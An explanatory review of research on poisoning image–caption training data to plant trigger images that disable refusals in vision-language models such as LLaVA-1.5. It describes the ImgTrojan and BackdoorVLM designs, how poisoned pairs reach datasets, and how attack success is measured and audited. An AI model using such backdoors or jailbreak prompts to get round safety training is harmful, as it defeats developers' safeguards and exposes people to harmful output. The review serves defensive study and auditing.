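# Poisoned image–caption data that disables safety behavior in vision-language models

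## How vision-language models learn from image–text pairs and where their refusals come from

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question from a user and writes a reply. Developers train such models on large collections of images paired with text, much of it from the open web or from datasets shared by strangers. They also want the models to refuse harmful requests, but an outsider who can tamper with the training data can undo part of that behavior. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) replaced the captions of a few training images with a jailbreak prompt, which is text that gets a safety-trained model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. After training on this data, the model answered harmful requests when they were accompanied by one of those images, and it described other images much as before. Most experiments on this attack used open models with 7 to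 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a network), so the results may not hold for larger models.

### One image and one question

Researchers usually test LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It has three parts. The vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, is CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The language model, which handles the text, is Vicuna with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The projector is a small network between the two that maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space.

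Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a market stall and asks what the stall sells. The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder then produces a vector (an ordered list) of 1,024 numbers for each square. The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the 13-billion-parameter version it needs a vector of 5,120 numbers for each token. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the projector converts the 576 vectors from 1,024 numbers each to 5,120. The converted vectors join the vectors for the words of the question in a single sequence. The language model then writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the picture.

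The photograph enters the language model as a sequence of 576 extra tokens, which pass through the same layers as the words. This is why a picture can, at least in principle, steer a reply the way a written prompt does.

Newer models keep the general plan, but some change its components. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses a single 35-million-parameter matrix, instead of a vision encoder, to map patches of raw pixels directly into the language model's input space.

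### Captions first, then instructions

Training usually has two stages. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) set this pattern with the original LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They began with 595,000 captioned web images and turned each into a one-turn conversation, in which the instruction asks for a brief description and the caption is the response. During this stage they froze the encoder and the language model, keeping their weights fixed, and trained only the projector. The projector learns to map the vectors for an image, such as a picture of a dog, to useful positions among the vectors for words.

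The next stage is visual instruction tuning, which is supervised training on triples of image, instruction and response. It updates the projector and the language model while the encoder stays frozen. The original LLaVA used 158,000 triples for its chatbot. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 captions to train the projector and then 665,000 examples for tuning, including 83,000 from one visual question-answering set and 40,000 text-only conversations. The whole run takes about a day on eight A100 processors, which probably explains why so many academic groups use this model for poisoning experiments. Captions can also appear in this stage, as responses to requests for a description. Tao and colleagues mainly place their poisoned pairs here. These are training examples whose text an attacker has replaced or written to plant a behavior.

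Both stages minimize the same quantity. For one training example it is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, I), with t running from 1 to T.

Here I is the image, x is the instruction, y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the response in the training data, and θ denotes the weights trained in this stage. The model assigns probability p_θ(yₜ | …) to the next token in that response, given the image, the instruction and the preceding response tokens. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average of L over the dataset. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so less probable tokens have a stronger effect on the weight updates.

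The formula has no term for safety or for whether y accurately describes I. If someone has replaced a caption with other text, training raises the probability of that text given the image, just as it would for an accurate caption. The attacker therefore needs no access to the training code. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, formalizes the case where the attacker controls only data by applying the same loss function, with the same weight, to clean and poisoned examples.

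Many groups lack the computing resources to update every weight of the language model, so they use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 5,120 by 5,120, it holds 26 million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of 16 together hold about 164,000. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes tuning LLaVA-1.5 this way, with LoRA on the language model and an ordinary trainable projector.

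Freezing the encoder is common but not universal. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) first trained only the projector on 2 million examples, then trained the encoder, projector and language model together on 62.8 million more. Conclusions about where LLaVA-1.5 stores a planted behavior may not apply to a model trained this way.

### Refusals come mostly from text

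The language model normally learns to refuse before developers attach a vision encoder to it. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, note that developers usually start from a language model that already has safety training. The amount of that training varies considerably. Llama-2-Chat went through supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further using people's judgments of competing answers. Vicuna had only supervised tuning, on roughly 150,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, so it seems to have learned its refusals by imitating ChatGPT's.

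The difference shows in text-only tests. Zong and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models a standard set of harmful requests and counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. Vicuna failed on 3.28 percent of the plain requests and Llama-2-Chat on none. When the requests included a short instruction about how to begin the reply, Vicuna failed on 69.42 percent and Llama-2-Chat on 7.5 percent. The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the gap does not isolate the effect of that step. But the results show that Vicuna, the language model LLaVA-1.5 starts from, refuses most direct harmful requests and usually fails to refuse once such an instruction is added. LLaVA-1.5's own tuning data does little to strengthen these refusals, because its 665,000 examples cover question answering, reading text in pictures, locating objects and general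 conversation, and none of the component datasets is a safety set. Zong and colleagues also found that visual tuning can weaken the inherited refusals.

Their remedy was a dataset called VLGuard, with 2,000 training images and about 3,000 instruction–response pairs. Each harmful image comes with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Each safe image comes with one acceptable request, which the response fulfills, and one harmful request, which the response declines. Several developers now use similar data. Aneja and colleagues' model was trained in its last stage on 3.2 million examples, including VLGuard, a set of hateful memes, and Think-in-Safety, which supplies written reasoning about whether a request is safe. After this stage, automated tests still found violations in 4.5 percent of cases with images, compared with 1.4 percent with text alone. Refusal appears to remain weaker when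 images are involved, even where developers train for it.

Other reports give less detail. Google DeepMind removed unsafe model outputs from Gemma 4's tuning data and applied further measures that the report does not describe. It found few policy violations in image tests run without external safety filters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists supervised tuning, then a stage in which a stronger model teaches the language model using only text, then reinforcement learning on tasks with and without images. Outside researchers continue to add safety training. *DailySafe* (2026) describes fine-tuning 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on VLGuard, on Think-in-Safety and on a set with several images per request, and training further copies by reinforcement learning with rule-based safety rewards.

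Researchers have not settled whether adding vision generally makes models less safe. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that an automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded 14.7 percentage points more often against Gemma 3, the first Gemma model to accept images, than against Gemma 2. The success rate then fell by 21.3 points against Gemma 4, which also accepts images. Disruption from the new visual components could explain the rise, but so could a flaw in Gemma 3's data or a change in its safety training, and outsiders don't have enough training details to tell which.

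LLaVA models are easy to attack, which matters when judging poisoning experiments that use them. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) compares five models on a public test of safety with images. LLaVA-1.6, the successor to the model these experiments usually use, scored lowest at 3.86, compared with 6.39 for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 6.81 for GPT-4V.

### Who writes the training pairs

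The largest collections come from web crawls. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built LAION-5B from pages archived by Common Crawl. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), LAION extracted image links together with their alt text, the description that a page's author attaches to a picture. It then used CLIP to compare each text with its image and discarded poor matches. This filtering removed about 90 percent of the pairs and left about 5.85 billion, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Anyone who publishes a web page can therefore supply both the image and the text of a potential training example, which may enter the dataset without anyone looking at it.

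These datasets can also change after publication. LAION-5B and its follow-up, DataComp CommonPool, distribute links instead of images (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025), so each user downloads whatever the links serve that day. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this by buying expired domains that the links point to. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks, which let users verify that a downloaded image is the one originally indexed.

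Someone who buys an expired domain controls only the picture, while the caption stays fixed in the index, so this route is less alarming for planted captions than the price suggests. An attacker who wants to choose the text as well has to get a whole image–caption pair into the collection. An integrity check won't catch such a pair, because it was malicious from the start. The exposure is also ongoing. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) documents a new crawl of DataComp's links, with a cutoff of April 3, 2026, for a corpus of 325.6 million caption rows.

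Datasets for visual instruction tuning are much smaller, and Tao and colleagues consider them easier to poison. They assume an attacker who uploads pairs to a dataset that a community shares. Later models keep reusing popular datasets. *LoopVL*, a model from September 2026, still drew 3.3 percent of its tuning tokens from LLaVA-1.5's 2023 mixture and 77.3 percent from another named collection of 22 million examples. Most of Aneja and colleagues' data was public as well. They inspected it by hand and found that five to ten minutes per dataset was enough to judge its quality. This is a sensible way to catch widespread errors, but it would seldom catch a handful of bad pairs. If 10 pairs in 10,000 are poisoned, a reader who samples 100 has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing at least one.

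Other models now write many of the captions. The roughly 10,000 descriptions that Tao and colleagues used in their experiments came from GPT-4V, through a dataset that LAION released. Aneja and colleagues had GPT-4o and o4-mini rewrite poor captions and wrong answers. Rewriting removes any text an attacker supplied, but only from the examples that are rewritten, and Aneja and colleagues left the data they rated excellent mostly unchanged. Rewriting also requires developers to trust the captioning model. Tao and colleagues warn that a compromised model could pass its behavior on to smaller models that learn from its output.

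### Backdoors and other ways to lose refusals

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "data poisoning" to mean injecting malicious training examples to change what the trained model does. Poisoning may damage the model generally, or it may plant a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In much of the literature, the trigger is a small patch or faint pattern stamped onto any picture, or an odd phrase in the text. The attack discussed here uses a trigger image, a whole, unaltered picture that unlocks the behavior when someone shows it to the trained model.

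A jailbreak is any method of getting a safety-trained model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks manipulate the input to a finished model and leave its weights unchanged. ImgTrojan instead alters the model during training so that an attacker can jailbreak it later, which makes it hard to classify. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 attack and vulnerability studies, and ImgTrojan is the only one it lists under both safety attacks and poisoning.

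A model can answer harmful requests without containing a backdoor. Its training data may include harmful requests paired with compliant answers but no trigger, and such examples also weaken refusals. They can get in by accident. Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard, a classifier for harmful text, on LLaVA-1.5's training data, and it flagged 247 examples that nobody is known to have planted. Harmless examples can have a similar effect, because tuning on ordinary visual tasks may overwrite some of what the language model had learned about refusing. Both kinds of data can cause untriggered safety loss, a general weakening of refusals that needs no trigger image. This loss can appear as readily with a holiday photograph or a blank square as with a picture an attacker chose, so harmful answers to one suspect image do not by themselves show that anyone planted a trigger.

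## What a poisoned pair contains and how it works

An attacker who plants a trigger image must choose the text the model will learn to produce in response to it. Tao and colleagues chose a jailbreak prompt, which the model outputs as if it were a caption. *BackdoorVLM* instead pairs the image with harmful requests and compliant answers. Both designs assume the same kind of attacker, but they work differently and leave different evidence in the dataset.

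### What the attacker controls

The attacker can add examples to a dataset that someone else will use for training. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or the gradients used to adjust them, and cannot control the loss function, the length of training or the rest of the data. *BackdoorVLM* calls this data-level control. Under training-level control, the attacker runs the fine-tuning, sometimes with a loss function designed to plant the behavior, and then releases the finished model.

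After training, the attacker must also be able to show the model the same image. Anyone else who has the image can use it too. The main risk is therefore that people who have the trigger image will obtain harmful answers. By contrast, poisons such as Shadowcast make a model misdescribe images to users who are unaware of the attack.

In a caption dataset, the attacker supplies only the image and the caption, and the developer's software adds the instruction. Tao and colleagues followed LLaVA's practice of using four differently worded requests for a description, so the model was trained on each poisoned pair four times in each pass through the data. They took popular jailbreak prompts from a public website and kept those that worked when typed into a target model. An attacker without access to the model that will be trained on the poisoned data would have to test prompts on a different one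 and hope that the results carry over.

### A jailbreak prompt in place of a caption

Tao and colleagues set aside 1,023 of their images for testing and trained on the other 9,198. In the main experiment, they picked 92 training images at random, a poison ratio of 1 percent, and replaced their descriptions with the same jailbreak prompt. They tried two prompts, each in its own copy of the dataset. The reversal prompt, which they label *anti*, tells the model to play a character that does the opposite of what the model normally would. The fiction prompt, which they label *hypo*, asks for a reply from the perspective of a fictional character.

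For a poisoned pair, I in the loss function for visual instruction tuning is the chosen image, x is the request for a description, and y is the jailbreak prompt. The data contain no harmful requests or answers, so the model is never trained to comply with harmful requests. It learns to write the same jailbreak prompt when given any of the 92 chosen images.

This association should be easy to learn because the encoder stays frozen and the picture is unaltered. The same file produces the same 576 vectors during and after training, so the model only has to recognize an input from its training data.

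### Two turns or one

The attack normally takes two turns. In the first, the user uploads the trigger image and asks for a description, and the model writes out the jailbreak prompt. In the second, the user sends a harmful request. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its input now includes the jailbreak prompt, much as if the user had typed it. Rule-based filters can catch typed jailbreak prompts, so the attack appealed to Tao and colleagues partly because the user never has to type one.

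A user can also skip the description and send the image and the harmful request together, so the jailbreak prompt never appears in the conversation. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with ChatGPT as the judge, skipping the description cut the attack success rate from 83.5 to 20.3 percent for the reversal prompt and from 28.1 to 0.4 percent for the fiction prompt. The untuned model answered 21.6 percent of plain harmful requests, so the one-turn attack worked no better than asking the untuned model directly.

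The drop is good evidence that the model complies mainly because of the written-out prompt. If training had linked the image directly to compliance, leaving out the description should have made little difference.

One result from the 13-billion-parameter model does not fit this pattern. With 9 poisoned images among the 9,198 (0.1 percent), the fiction prompt succeeded 22.2 percent of the time in two turns and 21.4 percent in one. The untuned model of that size answered 10.6 percent of plain requests. Either the image affected the model without any written prompt, or fine-tuning had weakened its refusals for every image. Repeating the test with an unrelated image would distinguish these explanations. Results for the reversal prompt in the same model were closer to the pattern, with success rates of 27.3 percent in two turns and 9.1 percent in one.

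### When a planted prompt beats a typed one

The two-turn attack has two steps, and each can fail. Let r be the probability that the model recalls the planted prompt when a user asks it to describe the trigger image, and let s be the probability that it answers a harmful request once the prompt is in the conversation. The attack success rate S should then be

S = r × s.

Tao and colleagues similarly say that their attack's success depends on how well the prompt works as plain text and how much of it the model reproduces from the image. They also call the typed prompt's success rate an upper bound on the attack's, which follows from the formula because r cannot exceed 1.

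They measured s by typing each prompt, along with harmful requests, into the untuned 7-billion-parameter model. The fiction prompt succeeded 69.2 percent of the time when typed and 28.1 percent when planted, which fits the formula if the model recalled the prompt about 41 percent of the time. The reversal prompt succeeded 48.6 percent of the time when typed and 83.5 percent when planted. The formula would then require r to be 1.72, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

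The formula also fails if we allow for harmful answers that need no jailbreak prompt. Suppose the model answers a share b of harmful requests even when it has not recalled the prompt. Then

S = r × s + (1 − r) × b.

This is a weighted average of s and b, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. If b is 21.6 percent, the untuned model's rate on plain requests, the maximum for the reversal prompt is still 48.6 percent. The same correction lowers the implied recall rate for the fiction prompt from 41 to 14 percent. Such estimates are of little use without a direct count of how often the model wrote out the prompt.

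Part of the excess depends on the judge. Tao and colleagues also report scores from the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B in the version they presented in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Llama-Guard scored the reversal prompt at 39.6 percent when typed and 44.6 percent when planted, a gap of 5 points compared with 35 under ChatGPT's judgments. But ChatGPT's judgments don't explain all of the excess, because in runs with fewer poisoned images Llama-Guard scored the planted prompt at 60 percent or more.

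Tao and colleagues note that a planted prompt sometimes succeeds more often than the same prompt typed. The image might add something the text lacks, but none of their experiments isolates such an effect, and the results from their larger model do not support it. With 9 poisoned images, the 13-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 27.3 percent with the planted reversal prompt and 85.7 percent with the typed one. For the fiction prompt, the rates were 22.2 percent planted and 35.4 percent typed. These results do not rule out an effect, because the smaller number of poisoned images could have masked it.

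Their cross-attack test suggests a simpler explanation. They typed both jailbreak prompts into each of the two smaller models they had poisoned with 92 pairs.

| Attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B, percent | Reversal prompt | Fiction prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Typed into the untuned model | 48.6 | 69.2 |
| Planted, used in two turns | 83.5 | 28.1 |
| Planted, used in one turn | 20.3 | 0.4 |
| Typed into the model poisoned with the same prompt | 81.2 | 22.4 |
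| Typed into the model poisoned with the other prompt | 14.0 | 12.2 |

In a poisoned model, typing the matching prompt worked about as well as showing the trigger image. Fine-tuning changed how the model responded to each prompt, so s should be measured on the poisoned model rather than the untuned one. With that value of s, the planted prompts beat the typed ones by only 2 and 6 points, and the formula roughly holds with a recall rate close to 1. On this reading, the fiction prompt did poorly because the model recalled it but still refused. Tao and colleagues do not name the judge for the cross-attack test. If it was Llama-Guard, the planted rates to compare are 44.6 and 23.0 percent, and planting still has no real advantage over typing.

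It is less clear why training a model to write a prompt changes how often it complies with that prompt. The loss rewards the model only for producing the words, not for acting on them. Success with the typed reversal prompt rose from 48.6 to 81.2 percent in the model trained on it, while success with the typed fiction prompt fell from 69.2 to 22.4 percent.

Tao and colleagues conclude that poisoning makes a model more vulnerable to the matching prompt and leaves the success rates of other prompts unchanged. The first claim holds when we compare prompts within each model. The matching prompt succeeded 81.2 percent of the time, against 12.2 percent for the other prompt, in the model poisoned with the reversal prompt, and 22.4 against 14.0 percent in the other model. The second claim conflicts with their baselines. The typed fiction prompt fell from 69.2 to 12.2 percent in the model poisoned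 with the reversal prompt, and the typed reversal prompt fell from 48.6 to 14.0 percent in the other model. Fine-tuning on some 9,000 ordinary descriptions may have made the model less responsive to jailbreak prompts in general. Typing both prompts into a control model fine-tuned only on clean data would show how much of the change came from the ordinary captions and how much from the poison.

The researchers also tested attacks delivered as images. An image showing the text of the reversal prompt succeeded every time against the model poisoned with that prompt, compared with 20.2 percent of the time against the untuned model. An image showing the fiction prompt succeeded half the time against the model poisoned with that prompt, compared with 18.6 percent against the untuned model. The success rate of adversarial images, whose pixels an optimizer has adjusted to provoke harmful answers,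 stayed at 20 percent. These rates are rough because the test used few images.

An auditor who lacks the trigger image can still test typed prompts. An unusually strong response to one known jailbreak prompt could mean that the prompt was in the training data, but this would be weak evidence because the two prompts already differed by about 20 points in the untuned model.

### Whether it matters who appears to be speaking

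Users normally type jailbreak prompts, but in the two-turn attack the prompt appears in the model's own reply. Tao and colleagues suggest that some chat formats help a model distinguish the two cases. Their evidence comes from Qwen-VL-Chat, whose language component has about 7 billion parameters. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, it had safety training based on human feedback.

For this test, the researchers chose harmful requests that Qwen-VL-Chat always answered when the jailbreak prompt was typed alongside them, so that the prompt's strength would not limit the result. They used a poison ratio of 1 percent, which had meant 92 pairs in the LLaVA experiments. The planted fiction prompt succeeded 30.1 percent of the time in two turns and 12.4 percent in one. The reversal prompt succeeded 23.1 percent of the time in two turns and 8.1 percent in one. Plain harmful requests succeeded 11.3 percent of the time.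 The two-turn attack still worked, but much less often than the best result on LLaVA.

Qwen-VL-Chat uses the ChatML format, which puts special tokens around each speaker's words, while LLaVA-1.5 only introduces each speaker with an ordinary word. Tao and colleagues hypothesize that the special tokens help the model distinguish a jailbreak prompt supplied by the user from one in its own reply, and that a prompt in its own reply may not have the same effect as one from the user.

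They did not test this separately, and the low success rates have other possible causes. Qwen-VL-Chat has different safety training and connects its image and text components differently, and it may have recalled the planted prompt less often. Fine-tuning may also have changed its response to typed prompts, as it did in LLaVA. A direct test would give an untuned model the same text in the user's turn and, separately, in the model's own turn, without a trigger image.

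Research on text-only models shows that speaker labels can change behavior considerably, but it does not establish the direction of the effect. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed an identical wrong claim either in a model's own reasoning or under an outside label, such as a user message or tool output. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. One model adopted a wrong claim about 83 percent of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3 percent of the time when it appeared under an outside label.

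If jailbreak prompts worked like these errors, a prompt in the model's own reply would be more effective than one from the user, the opposite of what the ChatML hypothesis predicts. But Chen and colleagues also cite work by Pan and colleagues in which most instruction-tuned models gave more weight to users' statements than to statements in the model's own turns, which would favor the hypothesis. Neither finding concerns refusals, so both are only indirect evidence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds. Special tokens may therefore be a weak safeguard as well.

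### Pairing the image directly with harmful answers

*BackdoorVLM* leaves out the jailbreak prompt and links the trigger image directly to compliance. The benchmark calls this attack ImgTrojan but notes that it is a simplified version of the original. Anyone comparing published success rates for "ImgTrojan" therefore has to check which version each rate comes from.

The benchmark's developers took 200 harmful requests from VLJailbreakBench, which pairs such requests with related images, and induced LLaVA-1.5 to write compliant answers. They combined each request and its answer with the trigger image, a demonstration picture from the original ImgTrojan work. They then mixed these examples with 20,000 clean ones, a poison ratio of about 1 percent.

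The training data also includes the same harmful requests without the trigger image, paired with responses that explain that the request violates social or ethical norms and decline it. Without these examples, training could lower the loss by making the model answer every harmful request, whatever the image. Because the same request now has opposite responses depending on whether the trigger image is present, training pushes the model to base its answer on the image.

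The stated poison ratio counts only the examples with compliant answers. If each request has one refusal, an attacker would have to insert about 400 examples, nearly 2 percent of the dataset.

This design works in one turn. With the trigger image, the attack success rate was 99.7 percent for the poisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B and 100 percent for the poisoned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 35.6 and 7.5 percent for the untuned models. Without the trigger image, the rate was zero for both poisoned models. These figures are not comparable with the 83.5 percent for the original design, because *BackdoorVLM* judges an answer only by its opening words.

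Qwen2.5-VL also uses special tokens to mark speakers, but they gave no visible protection here. This is compatible with the ChatML hypothesis, because that hypothesis concerns a jailbreak prompt in the model's own reply, and the direct design has no such prompt for the model to attribute to a speaker.

Trigger size seems to matter. At the same poison ratio, the developers stamped a 30-by-30-pixel noise patch at random positions on the images instead of using a whole picture. LLaVA-1.5 then answered 32.3 percent of harmful requests with the patch and 26.1 percent without it, so the model had barely learned the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that triggers covering a large area are easier to learn. Exact repetition may also help, since a whole trigger image gives the model the same visual input every time, while a patch appears on different pictures and in different positions.

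### What someone reading the dataset would see

The first design's data contains no harmful requests or answers, so searching it for dangerous topics will not reveal the problem. A reader would have to compare the text with the picture, or notice that a supposed caption gives instructions to a language model. The caption's length may not stand out, because the genuine captions in Tao and colleagues' training data average 230 tokens and run to as many as 664. With 92 poisoned pairs, the same text appears word for word under 92 unrelated images, so counting duplicate captions would reveal it, but that check would miss a single poisoned pair.

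The direct design is much easier to spot because each compliant example contains a harmful request and a harmful answer, and one picture recurs in 200 examples on unrelated subjects. On their own, the refusals look like the safety data that developers add on purpose. They become suspicious when a reader sorts the data by instruction and finds the same request refused with one image and answered with another.

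The designs also suit different datasets. An attacker can insert a jailbreak prompt as a caption in any collection of image–text pairs, including one built from web pages, because this design doesn't require the attacker to supply an instruction. The direct design works only with datasets whose contributors supply the instruction as well as the image and the response.

The reverse is true for someone who has only the trained model. A model with the first kind of poison writes out the jailbreak prompt when asked to describe the trigger image. A model with the second kind would probably give an ordinary description, because its poisoned examples pair the image only with harmful requests.

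## Measuring whether an image unlocks unsafe answers

To show that an image unlocks harmful answers, a tester has to rule out that the model would have given them anyway. The tester sends the same harmful requests to the poisoned model with the trigger image, with unrelated images and with no image. A high rate of harmful answers in all three conditions suggests that the model has lost its safety behavior even without the trigger. Because some images might draw harmful answers from any model, the tester then repeats the tests on a clean-tuned control, which is the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned pairs.

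Let A(m, i) be the attack success rate of model m with image i. The effect of the planted trigger is then

[A(poisoned, trigger) − A(poisoned, other)] − [A(control, trigger) − A(control, other)].

The bracketed term for the control removes any effect the image has without poisoning. Every condition must also use the same procedure, so if the attack takes two turns, the control must also include the request for a description.

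Neither of the main studies reports all four rates. Tao and colleagues trained a clean-tuned control, but they report no success rate for the poisoned model with an ordinary picture or no picture. *BackdoorVLM* gives rates with and without the trigger but compares them with the untuned model. Readers can easily miss this difference in baselines because both groups call theirs "clean".

### Two ways to subtract

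In ImgTrojan's best-known result, poisoning one image in about 10,000 raised the attack success rate by 51.2 points. The test used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and the reversal prompt, with ChatGPT as the judge. The poisoned model answered 60.0 percent of harmful requests when shown the trigger image, compared with 8.8 percent for the clean-tuned control.

60.0 − 8.8 = 51.2

This subtraction estimates what the poisoned pair added for a developer who was going to fine-tune on the dataset anyway, which is what an auditor needs to know. Subtracting the untuned model's rate on plain requests instead gives a smaller rise, because that rate, 21.6 percent, is higher than the control's.

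60.0 − 21.6 = 38.4

The 38.4 points measure how much an attacker gains over asking the released model directly. They include the effects of both the poisoned data and everything else that fine-tuning changed.

Tao and colleagues do not state whether the control saw the trigger image or had to describe it first. If the control received only plain requests, the 51.2 points also include any effect of the image and the extra turn. Under their second judge, Llama Guard, the poisoned model scores 80.0 percent and the untuned model 0.9, a rise of 79.1 points. They give no Llama Guard score for the control, so there is no Llama Guard equivalent of the 51.2-point figure.

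### How many responses the rate rests on

Tao and colleagues define the rate as harmful responses divided by all responses, but neither the paper nor the instructions released with their code give the number of responses. The published percentages suggest five per image. With five trigger images, Llama Guard's scores for the two prompts were 68.0 and 4.0 percent, which fit 17 and 1 out of 25. With nine images in the 13-billion-parameter model, its scores were 8.9 and 15.6 percent, which fit 4 and 7 out of 45. If so, the 60.0 percent for a single image is three harmful answers out of five.

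If the number per image was five, the smallest that fits, a 95 percent Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion from a small sample) runs from 23 to 88 percent. If it was ten, the interval still runs from 31 to 83 percent.

The baseline appears to rest on more requests, since five of the six published scores for text-only attacks on the untuned 7-billion-parameter model are consistent with a total of 111. If that total is right, ChatGPT marked 24 replies to plain requests as harmful and Llama Guard marked one. The difference between 3 in 5 and 24 in 111 under ChatGPT's labels could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08), but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between 4 in 5 and 1 in 111 under Llama Guard's labels.

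These calculations cover only the variation between responses. The single-image result also depends on one randomly chosen picture and one training run, and a different picture or run might have given a quite different rate. The 83.5 percent rate for 92 images is more reliable. Assuming five responses per image, it is based on 460 responses and has an interval of about 80 to 87 percent, though all the responses come from one training run.

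### Which requests enter the test

Tao and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least one baseline attack had gotten an unpoisoned model to answer it. This filter raises the absolute success rates because it removes the requests that the model refuses most reliably. Suppose the filter kept half of the original requests and the poisoned model would have refused all the others. A rate of 60 percent on the filtered list would then be 30 percent on the original one. The researchers do not report how many requests they dropped.

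The filter has the opposite effect on comparisons between attacks, where it favors the baselines over ImgTrojan. Each remaining request had succeeded with at least one baseline, while a request that only the trigger image could unlock would have been discarded. Plain requests were one of these baselines, so the untuned model's 21.6 percent probably overestimates the rate for harmful requests in general. A mistaken label could also have kept a request in the test, because one apparent success was enough.

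### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The untuned model's scores of 21.6 and 0.9 percent come from the same replies to plain requests, so ChatGPT and Llama Guard must have disagreed on at least a fifth of them. The model looks fairly unsafe or almost perfectly safe depending on which judge is used.

To check their labels, Tao and colleagues had two team members label 30 randomly chosen responses. The two agreed on all 30, but a sample that small can't rule out disagreement on about one in ten responses. The team also compared a random sample of ChatGPT's labels with human judgment and found 91 percent agreement. They do not give the size of this sample, and in their appendix they attribute the 91 percent to Llama Guard instead. An error rate near 9 percent matters most when harmful answers are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 9 percent of harmless replies would give a perfectly safe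 model a score of 9 percent, so the control's 8.8 percent might come entirely from labeling errors.

Their remaining check compared the two judges using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the share of replies on which the judges give different labels. Dₑ is the share expected from pairing all the labels at random. Alpha is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The researchers obtained an alpha of 0.75. If half of all labels were "harmful", Dₑ would be 0.5 and the judges would have disagreed on one reply in eight.

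That alpha pools the poisoned 7-billion-parameter models, excludes the baselines, and obscures large differences between runs. For the reversal prompt with 92 images, ChatGPT labeled 83.5 percent of the replies "harmful" and Llama Guard labeled 44.6 percent, so they disagreed on at least 38.9 percent. About 64 percent of all labels in that run were "harmful", so Dₑ is about 0.46 and alpha is at most 0.16. For the untuned model's replies, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about zero.

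Other tests of Llama Guard suggest that it seldom misses a harmful answer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama-Guard-3-8B, the version used on ImgTrojan, with human raters on 97 replies. It matched their consensus on 94.8 percent, and all five errors were harmless replies it had flagged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had labeled successful attacks and flagged 20 that the annotator had not. If it performed similarly on LLaVA's replies, most of ChatGPT's 21.6 percent would be false alarms. But both studies used text-only models and different requests, so their results are only a reason to lean toward the lower figure.

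*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to chance. However, the labels covered only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals on which judges rarely err, so the finding applies to disputed replies more than to a whole test. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong, so high agreement (alpha) between two automated judges can't replace a comparison with human labels.

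### When a different judge changes the conclusion

Wan and colleagues used eight methods to score the same set of replies from Llama-2 and Llama-3 to all 520 requests in a standard test set. Under an attack that adds an automatically optimized string to each request, human labels gave the models similar success rates of 4.2 and 5.0 percent. One classifier gave Llama-2 the higher rate, at 4.4 percent against 1.9 percent, while another gave Llama-3 the higher rate, at 7.7 percent against 3.5 percent, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. The human labels come from one annotator, but the classifiers contradict each other regardless of those labels.

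Large effects depended less on the evaluation method. Editing a model's internal activity to suppress refusals worked far better than the optimized strings by all eight methods, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. For ImgTrojan, both judges' scores rise sharply over the untuned model with a single trigger image, but they give conflicting results on whether more poisoned images make the attack stronger.

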